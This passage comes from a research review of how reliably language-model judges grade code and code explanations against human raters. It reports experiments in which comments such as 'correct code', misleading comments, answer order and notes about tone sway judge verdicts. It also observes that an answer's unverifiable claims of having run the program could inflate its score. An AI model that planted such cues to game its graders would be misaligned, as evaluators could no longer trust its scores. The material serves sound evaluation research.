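A judge that is too strict can still be used to compare systems, as long as it is equally strict with all of them. The human check in *SWE-QA* suggests that its judge was stricter with some systems than with others. Peng and colleagues asked three engineers to score answers that GPT-5.1 had produced in five ways: without the code, with two kinds of retrieval, and with the agent programs SWE-agent and OpenHands. The engineers saw the reference answers but did not know which method had produced each answer. The table compares their average scores with the judge's.

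| Method | Accuracy: people / judge | Completeness: people / judge | Clarity: people / judge | Total: people / judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the code | 8.75 / 9.62 | 7.52 / 7.37 | 18.12 / 16.86 | 66.43 / 61.41 |
| Retrieval of whole functions | 10.22 / 11.38 | 10.54 / 9.50 | 18.30 / 16.15 | 73.46 / 66.57 |
| Retrieval of 500-line passages | 10.05 / 11.45 | 10.67 / 9.44 | 18.40 / 16.28 | 73.62 / 66.79 |
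| SWE-agent | 13.54 / 12.94 | 14.07 / 11.44 | 18.50 / 16.34 | 81.79 / 69.20 |
| OpenHands | 13.88 / 12.26 | 13.98 / 11.60 | 18.47 / 15.59 | 82.33 / 70.79 |

The total scores from the human raters and the model judge put the five methods in the same order, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence of high agreement. But the methods fall into three obvious groups, and any competent rater would put the agents first and the answers without code last. That leaves only the order within the two close pairs, which a rater could get right by luck one time in four, compared with one in 120 for all five methods ordered at random. For both accuracy and completeness, the human raters and the judge disagreed on the order within both pairs.

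The judge and the engineers agreed much more closely on the order of the methods than on the size of the gaps between them. The engineers scored OpenHands 15.9 points higher than the answers without code, while the judge scored it only 9.4 points higher. The judge's scores were lower than the engineers' by about 5 points for the answers without code, 7 for retrieval and 12 for the agents. On accuracy, the judge gave the three weaker methods higher scores than the engineers did and the two agents lower scores. On clarity, the engineers scored OpenHands 0.35 higher than the answers without code, while the judge scored it 1.27 lower.

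Several things could have caused this. The judge had instructions to keep high scores rare, and the paper describes no such instruction for the engineers. That could account for the judge's lower totals, but not for its higher accuracy scores on the weakest answers. The engineers received all five answers to a question together, and seeing a good answer next to a poor one may have led them to exaggerate the difference. The agents may also have added true details that the reference answer lacked. The judge had to lower the score for any deviation from the reference, but an engineer might have given credit for those details.

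The averages cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also do not show whether people and a judge agree on individual answers, since the two could disagree about every answer and still give the same average. Peng and colleagues do not report how many questions the engineers graded, so the margin of error for the differences between the averages is unknown.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the engineers more closely on semantic search than on deep agentic search. Kappa between the judge and the engineers' majority was 0.78 for semantic search and 0.69 for deep search. On the 100-point scale, the judge's scores were typically 4.1 points away from the engineers' average for semantic search and 6.8 points away for deep search. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater length and complexity of the deep-search answers. Those answers were also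 more likely to earn a partial pass in the full results (about 19%, compared with 13% for semantic search), and verdicts near a boundary are the easiest to dispute.

This matters because the study was meant to compare the two kinds of search. According to the judge, semantic search passed 65.2% of the time and deep search 46.2%. The judge and the engineers disagreed on 13% of the verdicts for semantic search and 19% of those for deep search. The 19-point gap would disappear only if about four in five of those disagreements favoured semantic search and all of them were about whether the result was a pass, which is unlikely. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the gap was only 5.6 points, and a split of about three to two would be enough to erase it. The paper does not give the direction of the disagreements, which would settle the question.

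Judges' grades can't be corrected simply by adjusting for answer length. In *DeepRepoQA*, the judges' average was lower than the experts' by 4.9 points for answers of under 100 words, 1.2 points for those of 100 to 300 words, and 3.1 points for longer ones. Length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the gap between judges and experts. In Peng and colleagues' check, which used different judges and experts, the judges' grades were instead closest to the experts' for answers without code, which were typically very short.

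*DeepRepoQA* argues that its judges' typical error of 5.2 points is small compared with the gap of about 25 points between competing systems. But in its results, the six GPT-5.1 systems span only 18 points, and the best leads the next by less than 5. Averaging over hundreds of questions would remove most of the judges' error if it were random, but not a consistent preference for one kind of system, which could determine which of the top two ranks first.

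### Which person and which judge

A model judge's agreement with human raters can depend heavily on which rater it is compared with. The table gives the rank correlation between each judge and each expert in *DeepRepoQA*.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

GPT-5.4 was the best judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the worst when compared with Expert 1 alone, but the two swapped places when compared with only Expert 2 or only Expert 3. Averaged over the experts, the judges are almost tied, at 0.82 to 0.83.

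Experts 2 and 3 had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, but Expert 1's correlations with them were only 0.68 and 0.67. The researchers attributed this to Expert 1's idiosyncratic rating style. Expert 1's ratings also explain why the judges seem to agree with people better than people agree with one another, because they lower two of the three correlations between people but only a third of those between people and judges. Experts 2 and 3 agreed with each other as closely as the best judge agreed with either of them.

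GPT-5.4 agreed with Expert 1 more closely than either of the other experts did, so Expert 1 was not necessarily wrong, and there may be two defensible ways to read the rubric. Nobody can say which reading was better without an independent check of the facts in the answers. Researchers can't detect a second reading when only one expert scores the answers, and Van Mullem and colleagues' weighted kappa of 0.655 rests on one expert's scores.

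Stronger models do seem to be better judges when the difference in strength is large. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct, and compared five models' ratings of about 1,200 code summaries with those of nine people. GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge on both tasks, but it still often misjudged the code and the summaries. Models with tens of billions of parameters could not do the job. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current judges, but the gap between large and small models is a reason not to choose a judge on price alone.

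How closely model judges agree with people also depends on the type of task. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had people and model judges score code translated between programming languages, newly written code and summaries of code. The best judging methods reached a Pearson correlation with people of 0.81 for translation and 0.69 for new code. ChrF++, a simple measure of text overlap, reached 0.34 and 0.65, so the judges were barely ahead of it for new code. Wang and colleagues describe the judging as near-human for these two tasks but do not say the same of summaries, which are the closest of the three to an explanation of how code works.

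The differences are smaller among strong recent models. Opus 4.5 had the highest kappa in *SWE Atlas*, but with 200 judgments its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.81 to 0.95, which overlaps Gemini 3 Pro's interval of 0.69 to 0.87. Raghavendra and colleagues also compared three newer models on 1,306 items. Kappa was 0.84 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 0.75 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, and 0.74 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The newer judges therefore still disagreed on some verdicts, even with detailed yes/no items.

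Judges can also disagree about which system is better. Alebachew and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answer questions about Java projects without access to the code, then had each model grade both sets of answers.

| Judge | Average for Claude's answers | Average for GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.88 | 6.77 |
| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.08 |

Claude graded GPT-4o clearly higher, while GPT-4o graded Claude slightly higher. The two judges also differ by 1.33 points on the same set of answers, so their grades cannot both be close to those of the two engineers who checked 30 of the responses. The paper reports agreement between the engineers and "the LLM" without identifying which judge that was, so the high kappas of 0.77 and 0.87 may not apply to half of the grades.

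### Small samples and convenient answers

Thirty answers are also too few to distinguish between most of the results in this section. Alebachew and colleagues report an ICC of 0.82 for a single rater, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.90. The interval is wide enough to include both a judge as doubtful as the one in *RubberDuckBench* and one better than most. The calculation also includes the two engineers' agreement with each other, so it does not isolate the judge. The 800 answers graded by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues give a lower estimate with a much narrower interval, from 0.70 to 0.78.

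The choice of answers can explain why one judge seems better than another on average. A small sample can't, because it makes a result uncertain in both directions. Correlations rise when a sample contains both very good and very bad answers, and *DeepRepoQA* deliberately included answers from systems ranging from a model with no access to the code to its own best system. Alebachew and colleagues noticed that some of the models' answers almost copied the accepted Stack Overflow answer, which was also the reference. Such answers are also easy to grade, because any rater who can see that the two texts match will give a high score, whether or not the rater understands the code.

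The judge matched human grades less well on deep search than on semantic search, and the mix of answers does not fully explain the difference. Plain agreement was 81% on deep search and 87% on semantic search, and kappa was lower too. Verdicts on deep search were spread more evenly over the three classes, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and should, if anything, have raised kappa.

Van Mullem and colleagues chose their 100 answers to represent two known faults. Fifty came from a run with no length limit, in which the model tended to ramble, and fifty from a run that asked for about 100 words, in which it sometimes left out essential points. The judge's score matched the expert's exactly 55% of the time and was within one point 92% of the time. But the researchers had used the same 100 answers to revise the judge's instructions until agreement stopped rising, so some of the final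 agreement may reflect quirks of those answers. Holding back half of them for a final test would have given a fairer estimate.

They also conclude that recent models can surpass typical teachers' answers, because the judge gave the course's own teachers an average of 2.93 out of 5 and Gemini 3 Flash 3.34. But all 100 answers used to check the judge against the expert came from language models, so the study has no evidence that the judge grades teachers' answers as the expert would. Teachers write in a hurry and may assume things that the student already knows, and the judge could not allow for this because it was not given the student's question. The averages also cover different questions, since teachers had answered only 134 of the 170. The teachers may well have written worse answers, but a difference of 0.41 points is small for a judge whose score differs from the expert's nearly half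 the time, unless its errors are the same for both groups.

### The type of rubric

Neither question-specific rubrics nor general scales reliably produced better agreement. Question-specific rubrics produced both the low figure in *RubberDuckBench* and the high ones in *SWE Atlas*, and general scales mostly fell in between. An item in *SWE Atlas* needs only a yes or a no, while a rater in *RubberDuckBench* may have to decide whether an answer "implies" that a missing key is a real concern, and then choose the deduction. The people who wrote the *RubberDuckBench* rubrics had settled such cases among themselves as they wrote, but the model judge may have had only the rubric's text. This could explain much of the gap between 0.991 in *SWE Atlas* and 0.709 in *RubberDuckBench*, but the two benchmarks also differ in their questions, judges and statistics, so the comparison does not prove it.

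*DeepRepoQA* provides better evidence about separate criteria because it compares them on the same answers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each group of raters and for all six raters together.

| Criterion | Three experts | Three judges | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Relevance | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Clarity | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
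| Reasoning | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Like the experts, the model judges agreed least on clarity. Alpha was low within each group and across all six raters, which suggests a problem with the criterion or too little variation in the answers. A better judge would not fix either problem. If the experts and the models had each held a consistent but different idea of clarity, alpha would have been high within each group and lower across all six raters. On accuracy, the judges agreed with one another more closely than the experts did. They may have applied the scale more carefully, or models trained on similar material may make similar mistakes.

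### What a shared reference answer can hide

Every study in the table gave its judge a reference answer or a rubric with the expected facts, so having one cannot explain why their results differ. These aids may have raised agreement between judges and human raters in all the studies, including agreement on mistakes. An example Van Mullem and colleagues use to illustrate their judge contains a mistake.

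A student had written a program to calculate the distance between two points on the globe. It converted the angles from degrees to radians but never stored the results, so the rest of the program kept using degrees. The expert's reference answer and a model's answer both explained this, and the model's answer added that the student should round the final distance to the nearest whole number instead of cutting off the decimals. The expert and the judge both gave the model's answer 4 points out of 5. Both identified the core advice as right and noted the remark about rounding as an addition.

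But the assignment requires the distance to be rounded to the nearest whole number, and the student's program cuts off the decimals. For the assignment's own example, the corrected formula gives about 8,947.9 kilometres, and the expected output is 8948. A student who followed only the reference answer would get 8947 and fail the test again. The two raters agreed perfectly, but they had marked the answer down for including an extra remark that the student needed to fix the program.

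## Experiments that change an answer's surface or repeat the grading

Comparing a judge with people can show that they disagree, but seldom why. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the engineers less on deep-search answers than on semantic-search answers, but the two kinds of answer differed in several ways that could explain this. An experiment can separate such causes. The researcher changes one feature of an answer that doesn't affect whether it is correct, has the same judge grade both versions, and measures how the verdicts change. If the substance is the same, a systematic change in the verdicts must come from that feature.

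Changing only an answer's surface is easier with programs than with explanations, because a researcher can make a change that doesn't affect how the program runs, such as adding a comment. The most detailed experiments therefore had judges grade code.

### Comments, names and unused code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 problems from beginners' programming contests for each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution written by people, for a total of 2,000 programs. The researchers deleted the existing comments, then made six kinds of change that don't affect what a program does. The judge was given the problem and one program, with no tests or reference solution, and decided whether the program was correct.

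The table gives the results for Python. The first number in each pair is the percentage of correct programs that the judge accepted, and the second is the percentage of incorrect programs that it rejected.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 63.1 | 79.7 / 63.5 | 64.2 / 80.7 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2 / 51.0 | 88.1 / 51.8 | 82.8 / 65.3 |
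| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6 / 60.8 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 63.2 / 81.3 |
| Comment blaming a beginner | 79.6 / 71.0 | 76.0 / 67.8 | 53.2 / 86.8 |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | 60.5 / 82.5 | 68.8 / 76.5 | 48.7 / 85.5 |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3 / 55.4 | 84.3 / 51.8 | 73.0 / 69.0 |
| One added function that is never used | 77.7 / 67.2 | 81.6 / 56.8 | 60.7 / 80.2 |

When one number in a pair rises, the other nearly always falls. The changes mostly made the judges accept more programs or fewer, whether or not the programs worked. Half of the programs were correct. GPT-4o accepted 61% of all the programs in their original form, 71% when they carried the comment "correct code", and 39% when the comments misdescribed them. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 74% to about 72% in both cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 72% to 74% with the "correct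 code" comment, because it had been rejecting too many correct programs.

Benchmarks usually report how many answers pass, so a system that labelled all its programs "correct code" would gain ten points from GPT-4o over an equally good system that did not. An evaluator who checked only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the comments hardly matter.

That comment affected weaker models more. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 18% of the correct JavaScript programs without it and 53% with it. CodeLlama 34B, which is specialised for code, accepted 79% of the incorrect Python programs without it and 98% with it. Of the six changes, misleading comments affected GPT-4o's verdicts the most. It accepted 87% of the correct Java programs without them and 60% with them. The changes affected every judge, though Gemini 2.0 Flash was affected slightly less than the other general-purpose models. The comment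 crediting an expert had the weakest effect on the three judges in the table. With 200 programs of each kind, its shifts of up to about three points could easily be due to chance.

Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not more robust, partly because misleading comments shifted Llama 3.1 70B by 19 points on average and the 8B version by only 12. This comparison makes the 8B model look more robust than it is, because it accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs to begin with. Its acceptance rate could fall by at most 12 points, and it fell by 10. The 70B model's rate halved, from 49% to 24.5%.

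The judges had to decide only whether each program did its task, so a wrong comment should not have changed their verdicts, even though it is a real fault in a program. A reviewer who reads that a beginner wrote the code might reasonably look harder, but looking harder should catch more bugs without rejecting more working programs. With that comment, GPT-4o rejected more incorrect programs but also more correct ones.

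The effect of renaming variables is harder to explain, since people find random names confusing. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, the names may have made bugs harder to find, leading judges to accept programs because they found no bug. The table gives this some support, because renaming reduced all three judges' rejection of incorrect programs by more than it increased their acceptance of correct ones.

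Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. With eight, which made the Python programs more than five times as long, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and rejected 47% of the incorrect ones, down from 64%. Since the extra code did nothing, the judge was giving programs credit for their length.

### One program, accepted once and rejected three times

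Moon and colleagues print a judge's reasoning about a program that works out how long a group of people needs to travel through six cities. The journey has five stages of one minute each. A vehicle leaves on every stage each minute, and each type of vehicle has its own capacity. The program finds the smallest capacity, stores it as `neck`, and prints

`((N + neck - 1) // neck) - 1 + 5`

where `N` is the number of people and `//` divides and rounds down. The first part of the formula is the number of groups that must pass through the narrowest stage. If five people travel and the smallest vehicle holds two, there are three groups. The first arrives after five minutes and the others follow a minute apart, so the answer is 3 − 1 + 5, or 7.

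The judge, which Moon and colleagues do not name, accepted the original program and explained the formula correctly. They then added a comment saying that a novice had written the code and that it might not work as intended. This time the judge rejected the program, on the grounds that subtracting 1 was unnecessary and the formula should end in `+ 4`. But the original formula subtracts 1 and adds 5, which is the same as adding 4, so the proposed correction was equivalent to the original.

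The judge made the same mistake after two other changes, the misleading comments and an unused factorial function. The factorial function contains no hint that the program is wrong, so the novice comment cannot be the only trigger. Perhaps this judge was already close to making the mistake, and any small change was enough to cause it. One example cannot settle that, but averages over hundreds of programs show that some comments shift verdicts in a consistent direction.

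In a second example, the opposite happened. The task was to find how many power strips are needed to turn one socket into a given number of sockets, and the program wrongly printed 0 in some cases where one strip was needed. The judge rejected it at first. With the comment "correct code" added, the judge still noted that the output "logically" should be 1, but accepted the program. Anyone who sees only a judge's scores, as in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, could not detect this contradiction.

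### The order of two answers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. The 5,352 pairs of answers cover writing programs, repairing them and writing tests for them. Each pair has one right answer and one wrong answer, which the researchers identified by running the tests or comparing the output with the known result. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order.

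Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was better at judging new programs when the correct answer came first, but better at judging repairs when it came second, so a researcher cannot measure a judge's preference on one task and correct for it on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent and the most accurate, choosing correctly 82% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 80%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length before it answers, averaged 59%.

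In the later version of *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also changed variable names and added misleading comments, and found that all the models were sensitive to both. Moon and colleagues' changes included both of these, so the weakness is not limited to beginners' problems or to grading programs one at a time.

*CodeJudge-Eval*, a 2024 benchmark in which models judged whether programs were correct, found that a model able to solve a problem may still misjudge other solutions to it. This was still true in 2025, even though models had improved. In 256 of the newer benchmark's pairs on writing a program, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so it could solve each problem at least some of the time. It picked the right answer in only 70% of these pairs, compared with 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

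This probably happened because the problems were at the limit of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability, where its wrong attempts looked most plausible to it. A preference for its own writing cannot explain the result, since it wrote both answers. Its successors can solve much harder problems, but evaluators who use a strong model to grade its own answers still face the same difficulty, because the model is least likely to detect the errors it makes itself.

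### Notes attached to an answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used the pairs from *CodeJudgeBench* to test how judges react to descriptions of an answer. They left the programs unchanged and added a note to the judge's instructions. In one condition, the note described the first assistant as communicating "in a confident, constructive tone" and the second as hesitant. In another, it described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. The note always favored the first answer, which was correct in half of the trials.

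The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model for code, on pairs of newly written programs. The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them.

| Note about the first answer | Accuracy, right answer first | Accuracy, right answer second | Average accuracy | Chose the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% | 53% | 58% |
| Shows step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 32% | 53% | 71% |
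| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 24% | 51% | 77% |
| Refined revision | 87% | 17% | 52% | 85% |
| Confident tone | 93% | 8% | 51% | 92% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30% | 72% | 51% | 29% |

The average accuracy in the table is close to 50% in every row, so this judge could hardly tell a working program from a broken one even without a note. The notes influenced verdicts that were already close to guesses, rather than making a reliable judge worse.

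Qwen3-4B, a small general model from the same family, was a better judge, and its verdicts shifted less. Its average accuracy was 71% without a note and 72% with the note about confident tone, and the note raised how often it chose the first answer from 46% to 55%. But it gave a usable verdict on only 49% of these pairs, because it often wrote until it reached the length limit or started solving the problem itself. The pairs it judged may have been the easier ones, which would make it look steadier than it is.

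Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT model, but in all twelve conditions its overall accuracy on new programs is exactly 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's. Its accuracy is likewise always 8.50 points higher on repairs and 19.03 points higher on tests. Two models tested separately would not differ by a fixed amount to two decimal places, so these figures are not evidence about GPT, and they are a reason to repeat the rest of the experiments.

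Zhao and colleagues' experiment is also limited because it measured only how judges react to being told about a style. The note about confident tone did not make the answer more confident, and the "highly detailed" note did not make it longer. That may explain why the "highly detailed" note counted against an answer, whereas Moon and colleagues found that real extra length counted in a program's favour.

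### Repeating a judgment

Zhao and colleagues also had each judge grade the same case twice with the same instructions. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict both times on 59% of the pairs of new programs without a note, and on 86% with the note about confident tone. It looks much more reliable with the note, but its accuracy was only 8% when the note favoured the wrong answer.

Most of the gain comes from chance agreement, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. With the note, a judge that picks the first answer at random 92% of the time would repeat itself on 0.92² + 0.08² of the pairs, or about 85%. Without the note, chance agreement would be about 51%. Kappa between the two gradings falls from about 0.15 without the note to roughly 0.05 with it. The judge repeated itself more often because it nearly always gave the same reply, rather than because it was grading each program more consistently.

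Many evaluators grade each answer several times and take the average or the majority. Whether this helps depends on why the judge goes wrong. Suppose a judge's scores for a certain style of answer are 3 points too low on average, and also vary at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. The typical error of an average of n gradings is

typical error = √(3² + 2² ÷ n)

The error is 3.6 points for one grading, 3.1 for the average of five and 3.0 for the average of a hundred. Averaging repeated gradings shrinks the random part of the error towards zero but does not change the bias.

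The same holds for majority votes. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right each time, and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three votes is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. If it always gets the same 70% of cases right and the other 30% wrong, the majority is also right 70% of the time, however many votes are taken.

Real judges are much closer to the second case, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026). They used four sets of answers, one of which came from technical support, but none contained explanations of code. They estimated how strongly errors were correlated across repeated votes by the same judge, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the judge makes the same mistakes every time. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for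 the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

To predict what extra votes will achieve, they assume that each case has its own probability q that the judge gets it right, which varies from case to case as

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the error correlation. When ρ is near 1, q is close to 0 or 1 for almost every case, so another vote is nearly certain to repeat the last one. The table applies the formula to a judge with an average accuracy of 70%.

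| Error correlation | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Even an error correlation of 0.7, typical of the more independent judges in the study, removes nearly all the benefit of extra votes. On LLMBar, the formula's predictions were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independent errors. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a gain small enough to be chance. Panels that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent, so models from different companies share some mistakes.

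Claude Opus 4.5 graded so consistently in *SWE Atlas* that repeating the grading could hardly improve its results. Peng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues repeat the grading in their benchmarks, which protects against an unlucky score but not against a judge that always marks down a certain kind of answer.

### From programs to explanations

Judges that score explanations of code usually grade one answer at a time, so a preference for the first or second answer does not apply. They also have a reference answer, which the judges in Moon and colleagues' experiment did not. Moon and colleagues leave open whether a reference would reduce the biases. It probably would for the facts it contains, since outside cues had the strongest effect on judges that could not tell which answer was right. But answers often contain claims that the reference does not mention, and the judge must assess those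 without it.

The finding most likely to carry over is that judges give credit for claims about quality. A model explaining a codebase may write that it has traced every call or confirmed the behaviour by running the program. Unless the judge can check that claim, it has the same effect as the comment "correct code". It may be even more effective in an explanation, because some rubrics, including those of *SWE Atlas*, call for observations from the running program. A judge that sees only the text cannot distinguish a real observation from an invented one.

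Length and layout probably matter too. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers on LLMBar and measured a resulting bias of 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the small Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often. This is more encouraging than Moon and colleagues' result for large and small models, and it is consistent with the steadiness of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed one verdict in seven.

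*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a software library that edits written answers, comes closer to the grading of prose. Some edits keep the meaning, so the score should stay the same, while others change the meaning, so the score should move. The second kind is necessary because a judge that gives every answer the same score would pass the first test perfectly. In its preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was reliable throughout, and small changes in formatting or wording shifted scores.

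These results make it likely, but do not establish, that a fluent style can raise an explanation's accuracy score, because none of the experiments with code compared accuracy scores for the same explanation written in different styles. The evidence from ordinary grading is suggestive at best. Programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study said ChatGPT's polished writing had led them to miss errors. Scores for accuracy and coherence also tend to rise together, though not necessarily because style affects the accuracy score.

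A simple test of whether style affects a judge's accuracy scores would use the first and last answers in the earlier table of invented replies about the C++ map. Both contain the same true statements, but the last one has them shuffled. A judge should give both the same score for accuracy and the shuffled one a lower score for coherence. If the shuffled answer also scored lower for accuracy, style would be affecting that score. A researcher could then reverse the order of the criteria to see whether scoring clarity first moves the accuracy score in the same direction. To test the effect of a confident tone, the researcher could add "I have checked this carefully" to a true answer and to a false one, and see how much each answer's score rises.

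It is hard to change an answer's surface without changing its substance. Adding an unused function leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, but a longer explanation usually makes more claims, some of which may be wrong. Hedging also changes what an answer claims, so a judge could fairly give "this will not compile" and "this may not compile" different marks for accuracy. Any such experiment would need people to confirm that each pair of versions makes the same claims. It would also have to separate the effect on the judge from what readers want, since developers often prefer shorter explanations.

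Style can also help a judge. Jiang and colleagues' judges were right 71.4% of the time on average when they saw a model's whole reply, including its explanation, compared with 70.3% when they saw the code and its comments and 69.3% when they saw only the code. The prose may have helped them follow the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, did slightly worse with the whole reply than with the code and comments (80.6% against 82.0%). Reducing an answer to its claims could therefore make a weak judge less accurate, even if it removed a bias.

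Real projects contain outdated comments, which pose a further risk when a judge reads the source code to check an explanation. A model that relies on such a comment will give a wrong explanation, and a judge that relies on the same comment will mark the explanation as accurate. Repeating the judgment would not help, nor would adding a second judge that also relies on the comment.

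## Experiments that compare grading methods

Repeating a judgment does little to help a judge that keeps making the same mistakes, so researchers have also tried changing how the judge grades. They give it a different rubric or scale, have it check one criterion at a time, or combine it with other judges or with people. To test a change, they grade the same material with the old and new methods and measure which comes closer to human grades. The experiments below used programs, essays and biology answers rather than explanations of code, so whether their results apply to such explanations depends on why each method worked or failed.

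### Question-specific and general rubrics

Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, graded two sets of student Java programs. One set had 80 answers to a university exam on object-oriented programming, in which students completed seven parts of a program for 35 marks. The other had 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website.

Two final-year students graded both sets together, using question-specific rubrics that divide each solution into steps worth one or two marks, with no partial credit. The rubrics for the algorithm problems allow for different approaches. For a program that checks whether two words are anagrams, the rubric has separate lists of steps for counting letters in one table, counting them in two tables, and sorting both words.

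Pathak and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-4o models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old, as judges:

- One judge gets the whole rubric and grades every step in a single request.
- One judge gets a single step per request, and a program adds up the marks.
- A panel of models grades the work, and the majority score counts. The panel also sees a model solution.

They ran the panel with a question-specific rubric and with a general one. Besides correlation and kappa, they calculated a measure called leniency:

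leniency = average of (judge's score − people's score), with both scores as fractions of full marks

A judge that gave full marks where people gave none would score 1, and one that did the reverse would score −1.

| Method | Exams: correlation | Exams: kappa | Exams: leniency | Algorithms: correlation | Algorithms: kappa | Algorithms: leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.72 | 0.43 | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.32 |
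| General rubric, panel | 0.90 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Question-specific rubric, panel | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.07 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Question-specific rubric, one judge, whole rubric | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.08 | – | – | – |
| Question-specific rubric, one judge, one step at a time | 0.74 | 0.30 | −0.33 | – | – | – |

Pathak and colleagues conclude that question-specific rubrics are substantially better, but the panel's results clearly support this only for the algorithm problems. On the exams, the question-specific and general rubrics did almost equally well. They suggest that this is because most students wrote something close to the model solution, so the panel could compare answers with it even when using a general rubric. A single model solution helps less when a problem has several good solutions.

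If that is right, question-specific rubrics should matter most for questions about code that have several acceptable answers, which may include questions about why a programmer chose a design. A question about where a feature is located usually has one right answer, so a reference answer may be enough.

The comparison also favours question-specific rubrics, because the people whose grades served as the standard had used those same rubrics. Another general rubric in the study gives 15 of its 100 points for efficient memory use and 10 for formatting. A judge that applied it perfectly would still disagree with people who gave marks only for the steps of a solution. The practice website had already classified the 150 algorithm solutions as correct, wrong, too slow or unable to compile. Comparing the grades with those results would have been a fairer test.

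### Longer scales, and repairing the code first

On a ten-point scale, a judge must give the same score to answers of slightly different quality, so a longer scale might be more accurate. Memon and Mohamed (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*, had GPT-4 grade short Java programs on scales of 10 and 100 points, then divided the 100-point scores by ten. They also compared direct grading, in which the judge applies the rubric to the program as it stands, with a method in which the judge first repairs the program, then deducts marks according to the number and seriousness of the repairs.

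Another model wrote the programs, imitating poor, moderate and good students. The table gives the average score from human teaching assistants and how far each method's average was above or below it. The paper does not give the number of programs.

| | Poor | Moderate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average out of 10 | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| Direct, 10 points | +0.93 | +0.44 | −0.29 |
| Direct, 100 points | +1.67 | +0.53 | −0.02 |
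| Repair first, 10 points | +1.98 | +1.05 | +1.16 |
| Repair first, 100 points | +3.47 | +1.69 | +1.22 |

In five of the six comparisons, the average grades were further from the human scores on the longer scale, although Memon and Mohamed conclude that it brought both approaches closer. Repairing first on the 100-point scale gave averages 1.2 to 3.5 points too high, but they write that it often came within half a point of the human grades.

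The longer scale also made good and poor programs harder to tell apart. The average human grades for the two groups differed by 5.6 points. With direct grading, the gap was 4.3 points on the short scale and 3.9 on the long one. When repair came before grading, the gap fell from 4.7 to 3.3.

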